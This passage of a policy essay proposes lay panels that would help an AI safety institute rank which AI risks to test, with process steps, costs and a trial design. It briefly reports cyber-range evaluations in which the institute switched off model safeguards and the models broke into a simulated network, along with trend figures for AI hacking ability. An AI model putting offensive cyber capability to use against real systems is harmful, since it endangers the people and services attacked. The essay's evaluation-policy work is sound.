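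It also asks lay people to do the work that the proposal leaves to specialists, and it rewards skill at tricking a machine, which the people who know most about a harm may lack. A fraud victim, for example, may be unable to make a chatbot write a convincing scam.

The Collective Intelligence Project recommended wider public red-teaming as well as a public say in decisions, and hoped the red-teaming would catch diffuse social effects. That seems optimistic for overreliance. A user may slowly lose the habit of thinking problems through even if every answer the chatbot gives is correct and polite, and an afternoon of probing would not reveal that loss.

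Red-teaming can help identify concerns, however. Someone who tests a chatbot in a dialect its developers neglected may find a harm that nobody had listed. An institute could add that harm to the list it gives a lay panel, which would still have to decide how much the harm mattered.

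## How an AI safety institute could run and test such a process

Officials could reject a lay process because much of an institute's work is secret and AI may change too quickly for a panel to keep up.

### What lay people would need to see

The British institute does not disclose the full scope of its methods and objectives, but a panel choosing between risks would need little of that material. To weigh fraud against attacks on hospital computers, a member needs to know roughly how many people each could hurt, whether newer models make each easier, and whether anyone already tests for them, but she does not need to see the prompts, the test design or the intelligence reports behind it.

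The institute already publishes this kind of information about some of its sensitive work. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so ordinary users would not see this performance. The models had to find their own way in because the institute had not planted one. A panel could learn from this account that the risk was growing quickly, and an attacker would get little help from it.

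Secrecy matters more for chemical and biological weapons, since the institute leaves the details of that work out of its agenda. A panel can learn from public sources how deadly a pandemic might be, but not how close current models are to helping someone start one. The institute could reserve a fixed share of its staff time for classified work and let the panel advise on the rest. Panel members would know the size of the reserve and its general subject. The institute might be tempted to enlarge the reserve if it disliked the panel's choices, so ministers would have to fix the share at the start, and an outside auditor with security clearance would have to confirm that the reserved work needed to be secret.

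A list of what the institute doesn't test is also sensitive, because criminals could use it to find gaps in testing and companies could see which faults would probably be missed. For some risks, staff would have to reply that they could not say whether a test existed. The panel's chair could publish how often they gave that answer. If they gave it for half the risks the panel asked about, the panel would have to guess which of those were already tested.

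### How much changes in a year

A JLA partnership takes 12 to 18 months, and AI models can change a great deal in that time. In February 2026 the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. At that rate, if models could do one-hour tasks when a partnership started, they could do tasks of about six hours after 12 months and about 14 hours after 18 months.

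The estimate is rough. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that staff had timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. In November 2025 the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would mean less than a threefold rise in a year. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and results for software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, implied 4.2 months.

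Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the February trend predicted, and the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. Both came close to completing all of its longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. The sixfold figure may therefore be too low.

The institute's own specialists have trouble keeping up with the models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that they took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and that a model solved it the first time they used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. According to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected any model to pass until 2027.

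However, the range went out of date because it was too easy, and its subject still mattered. A panel that had asked in April 2026 for more tests of attacks on public services would have looked well informed by December. The speed of AI progress is a strong reason for specialists to keep rebuilding their tests, but a much weaker reason to exclude lay people from choosing the subjects, which change more slowly. Most of the government's subjects from 2023 survived in some form in the 2025 agenda. The doubling time applies only to cyber tasks and doesn't measure how fast people come to depend on chatbots.

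Some subjects become urgent within months, as the prospect of AI systems building their successors did in 2026. The government wrote in 2023 that the institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", and the institute would fail at this if staff had to wait for a panel before testing something new. A lay process should therefore be able to add to the agenda or question it, but should never hold up an urgent test.

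### What institutes and governments have tried

Examples of AI safety institutes asking lay people what to test are hard to find, although institutes outside Britain and the US may have done so without much publicity. The 2023 plan for the British institute suggested platforms for public input and a panel to help with risk assessment and red-teaming, but the panel's members would have been experts from a range of countries and disciplines.

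In March 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service, then part of the same department as the AI Security Institute, held the first meeting of its Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel's chair described it as a pilot in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026). The panel includes people outside the usual technical circle, and the government had planned for it to draw on frontline public sector workers as well as industry, academics and civil society groups. It advises on projects such as AI tutoring tools for pupils, and advises ministers on matters such as how to buy AI systems. However, it deals with how the government uses AI and does not rank risks for an institute to test.

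People outside government have proposed going further. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, aims to make community assemblies part of international AI governance and was designing them in September 2026. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) suggested linking the international network of institutes with a new United Nations scientific panel, so that a more global group would define what the institutes measure. The panel consists of 40 researchers, so this would involve more countries but not lay people.

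### An illustrative process in 20 weeks

The process below is an illustration, and no institute has adopted it. It keeps the main stages of a JLA partnership but shortens them, mostly by having paid staff work on it full time.

| Step | Who does it | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope | The institute, with ministers' agreement | 3 |
| Collect concerns | Anyone who wants to contribute | 4 |
| Check what is already tested | Institute staff and an outside reviewer | 4 |
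| Brief the panel and rank the concerns | A lay panel | 3 |
| Check the translation | Test designers and people who raised the concerns | 2 |
| Reply to each priority | The institute | 4 |

The institute would begin by publishing the scope, the share of staff time the panel could advise on and any subject that ministers had ruled out. If the government still did not want the institute to focus on bias, people should know before they wrote about it. The scope would also have to be concrete. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a 2024 survey that asked about particular uses of AI, such as policing and healthcare, because people's views vary with the use. A question about "AI risk" would probably draw answers ranging from complaints about search engines to fears of extinction.

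The institute would collect concerns openly, much as a partnership does, with organisers seeking out fraud victims, bank staff, teachers and others who have dealt with the harms. It could also keep a reporting channel open all year. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued for public reporting at a Harvard panel in September 2026. He warned that limiting evaluation to a few approved organisations would lose useful insights, "because we don't know what we don't know" (Harvard Gazette, *Who's in charge here?*, 2026). His argument also counts against relying on a small chosen panel, which is a good reason to let anyone submit concerns even though only the panel ranks them.

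The check on existing tests is the step that would differ most from the JLA's version. A JLA partnership removes questions that research has already answered, and it relies on reviews up to three years old. At the February rate, the length of the cyber tasks models can do would grow about 200-fold in three years, so a test of a three-year-old model would be almost no use for judging a new one. Staff should therefore keep every concern and label it as tested on current models, tested only on older ones, not tested, or confidential. The panel could then recommend less work on a subject as well as more. An outside reviewer would need to check the labels, because staff could easily mark "overreliance" as tested when they had measured only whether people accept wrong answers.

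Organisers would then cut the list to about 30 concerns, and a panel would choose ten. Half the panel could be citizens drawn by lot, and the other half people who had suffered or dealt with harms from AI. Specialists would brief the panel and answer questions, but would not vote. Giving specialists half the votes would be a reasonable safeguard in normal use, but in a trial it would make it hard to tell what the lay members had contributed.

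*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for a different decision. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would select three sets of principles for AI models, and companies would have to use one of them to win federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the candidate sets but not choose between them. The participants would have three months of briefing before a two-year term, and the centre could recall them if AI capabilities changed.

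Three months is a long time for briefing when the whole process has to finish in 20 weeks. Fixed terms would help, because an institute could train its panel once and call it back for a day when something unexpected happened. After two years, however, members might think much like the staff who briefed them, so the institute should replace half of them each year.

In the translation check, people who had raised a concern would judge only whether the planned test captured it. Frontline workers, such as benefits advisers, could also supply examples of questions answered well and correctly, without knowing how to score a model. Tennison's panel found that public bodies often lack collections of such examples, and without them it is hard to judge a chatbot's advice.

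The institute would publish a reply to each of the ten priorities. It might promise a test by a set date, point to an existing test, pass the concern to another body, or decline for one of the reasons it had published at the start. A named official would report on all ten a year later. The panel would rank the concerns again each year, or sooner if new models had new capabilities. The institute would have to call early meetings sparingly, because if the panel met after every alarming headline, its rankings would mostly reflect news coverage.

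### Which JLA rules would carry over

Most of the JLA's rules about fairness would transfer easily. AI companies would not fund the process or vote in it. The chair would come from outside the institute, as a JLA adviser comes from outside the partnership. Everyone involved would declare their interests, and the organisers would publish the original comments beside their summaries. The JLA also lets steering group members keep their names out of public documents, which would suit fraud victims and officials who work on security.

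The institute could also publish questions outside its scope in a separate report, as some partnerships have done. If ministers had excluded bias, for example, the report could show other regulators and funders what people had written about it. This would give panel members a way to raise concerns that the institute could not accept.

The rules on who may take part and how to handle answered questions depend on medicine and would not transfer. A partnership starts when a patient group or another organisation outside the funder asks for one, while an institute would be starting a process to examine its own choices. The institute would have more control over the scope and budget than NIHR has over a partnership. An independent chair would only partly correct for that, so a parliamentary committee might be better placed to commission the process.

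### A quick survey or a full partnership

A survey would be much faster. The Office for National Statistics spent 26 days in June 2026 asking adults in Great Britain about AI's benefits and risks, among other things, and the American vote on evaluations took two weeks. However, Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that American polls show clear support for action on AI but little agreement about what to do first.

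People can also reach a more specific judgement when they have time to look at something closely. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports a survey in which 52% wanted the government to consult the public before introducing AI in public services, while one in five would leave the decision to experts. The same organisation ran workshops on Magic Notes, a tool that writes transcripts and summaries for social workers. After discussing and reviewing it, 74% of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks. At the start, only 13% were satisfied with how social care worked, but that answer was about the service, not the tool, so the two figures do not show that discussion changed anyone's mind about AI.

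| | Quick survey | 20-week process | Full JLA partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two to four weeks to collect answers, plus preparation | About five months | 12 to 18 months |
| Organisers' work | Writing the questions and paying for a sample | About 140 working days | Roughly 80 to 200 working days |
| Who ranks | 1,000 people or more | About 30 people per panel, after a briefing | Hundreds or thousands by survey, then 12 to 30 at a workshop |
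| New subjects | Only if people can add their own | Yes | Yes |
| Discussion | None | Several days | One day |

The figure of 140 days is based on a full-time coordinator, 30 days for an information specialist and 10 for the chair. It excludes technical staff, whose time is the scarcest resource. The JLA counts checking the evidence among its most labour-intensive stages, and the institute's own experts would have to do much of that work.

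Paying the panel would cost little by comparison. Sixty members working five seven-hour days at NIHR's rate of £27.50 an hour would cost about £58,000, which is less than 0.1% of the British institute's annual budget and under 1% of the American centre's much smaller one.

An institute could test whether a survey produces the same priorities as a panel. If it does, the institute would have no practical reason to pay for the panel.

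### A trial

Before collecting concerns, the institute would write down which risks it planned to test over the next year, how many staff days each would get and why. It would give this record to an outside body that could hold classified material, such as an auditor. Without this record, staff could later say they had always meant to test whatever the panel chose, and no one could check.

The record would also have to separate the panel's effect from that of ministers. In November 2026, as 10 Downing Street announced, the prime minister gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. Work like this takes staff away from other subjects whether or not a panel exists. The institute would log each change to its plan, with the reason, as it happened, and the auditor would compare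 the log with the meeting minutes.

Two panels of 30 would then rank the same 30 concerns separately, and each would choose ten. If both chose at random, they would agree on three or four on average, and on six or more only about 4% of the time. If they agreed on only three or four, the choice would have depended on who was on each panel, and the institute should not reorganize its work around either list. At the same time, a representative sample of the public would rank the same 30 concerns in a survey. Staff would also write down the ten they expected the panels to choose.

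Twelve months after publishing its replies, the institute would report what it had added, dropped or moved up or down, measured in staff days and tests run. Adding a paragraph about fraud to a new agenda would not count as a change. The trial would take about 17 months, as long as many partnerships take, but the panel's advice would be available after the first five months.

The trial could also test whether binding recommendations have more effect than advice. Suppose the panels chose eight concerns that were not in the institute's original plan. The organisers could pick four at random to be binding unless the institute objected on grounds it had published beforehand, and leave the other four as advice. If the institute later ran tests on four of the eight, all four would be binding ones by chance only once in 70 times. Three or more would be binding by chance about a quarter of the time,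 so that result would be weak evidence that binding recommendations have more effect. Several institutes would need to run the trial, or one would need to repeat it, to detect anything but a large difference.

An outside team should run the comparison, because the institute would have an interest in showing that its original plan was sound and campaigners for public participation would have the opposite interest.

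### Which results would count for each view

The case for letting specialists and ministers choose would be strengthened most if the panels' lists matched the original plan, because the process would then have added no information. It would also be strengthened if the panels disagreed with each other, or if both filled their lists with familiar harms after a fair briefing and dropped weapons and loss of control. Showing that lay people chose worse, however, would require an independent standard of "worse". For this, outside specialists could rate the panels' new concerns and new ideas from staff, without knowing which were which, on whether a test could measure the harm and whether advanced models would increase it. They should not rate how much the harm mattered, since that is the judgement in dispute.

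The case for sharing the choice would be stronger if the panels agreed on concerns that staff had neither predicted nor planned to test, outside specialists thought those concerns could be tested, and the institute then spent staff time on them. If staff had predicted the concerns but not planned to test them, the panels' main contribution would have been pressure to test them, since staff already knew what worried people. If the people who raised the concerns rejected most of the planned tests at the translation check, lay people could still help choose subjects, but the institute could not claim to be acting on their concerns.

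Any university might be able to test some of the panels' concerns. Defenders of the present arrangement could then fairly say that the institute should save its access to unreleased models for other work. The panels would still have found gaps, and the best response would be to pass these concerns to a research funder.

If the binding priorities led to tests and the advisory ones led only to replies, that would support people who want the public to have real power. If the institute acted on both equally, advice would have been enough, at least while the institute was being audited. Ministers might also overrule the binding priorities, which would show that the institute did not have full authority to let the public decide.

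No result would settle all of the disagreement. Someone who thinks people exposed to a risk are owed a say would still think so if the panels had chosen exactly the same list as the staff. A minister who believes voters have already delegated the choice could reasonably keep that view even if a panel chose well.
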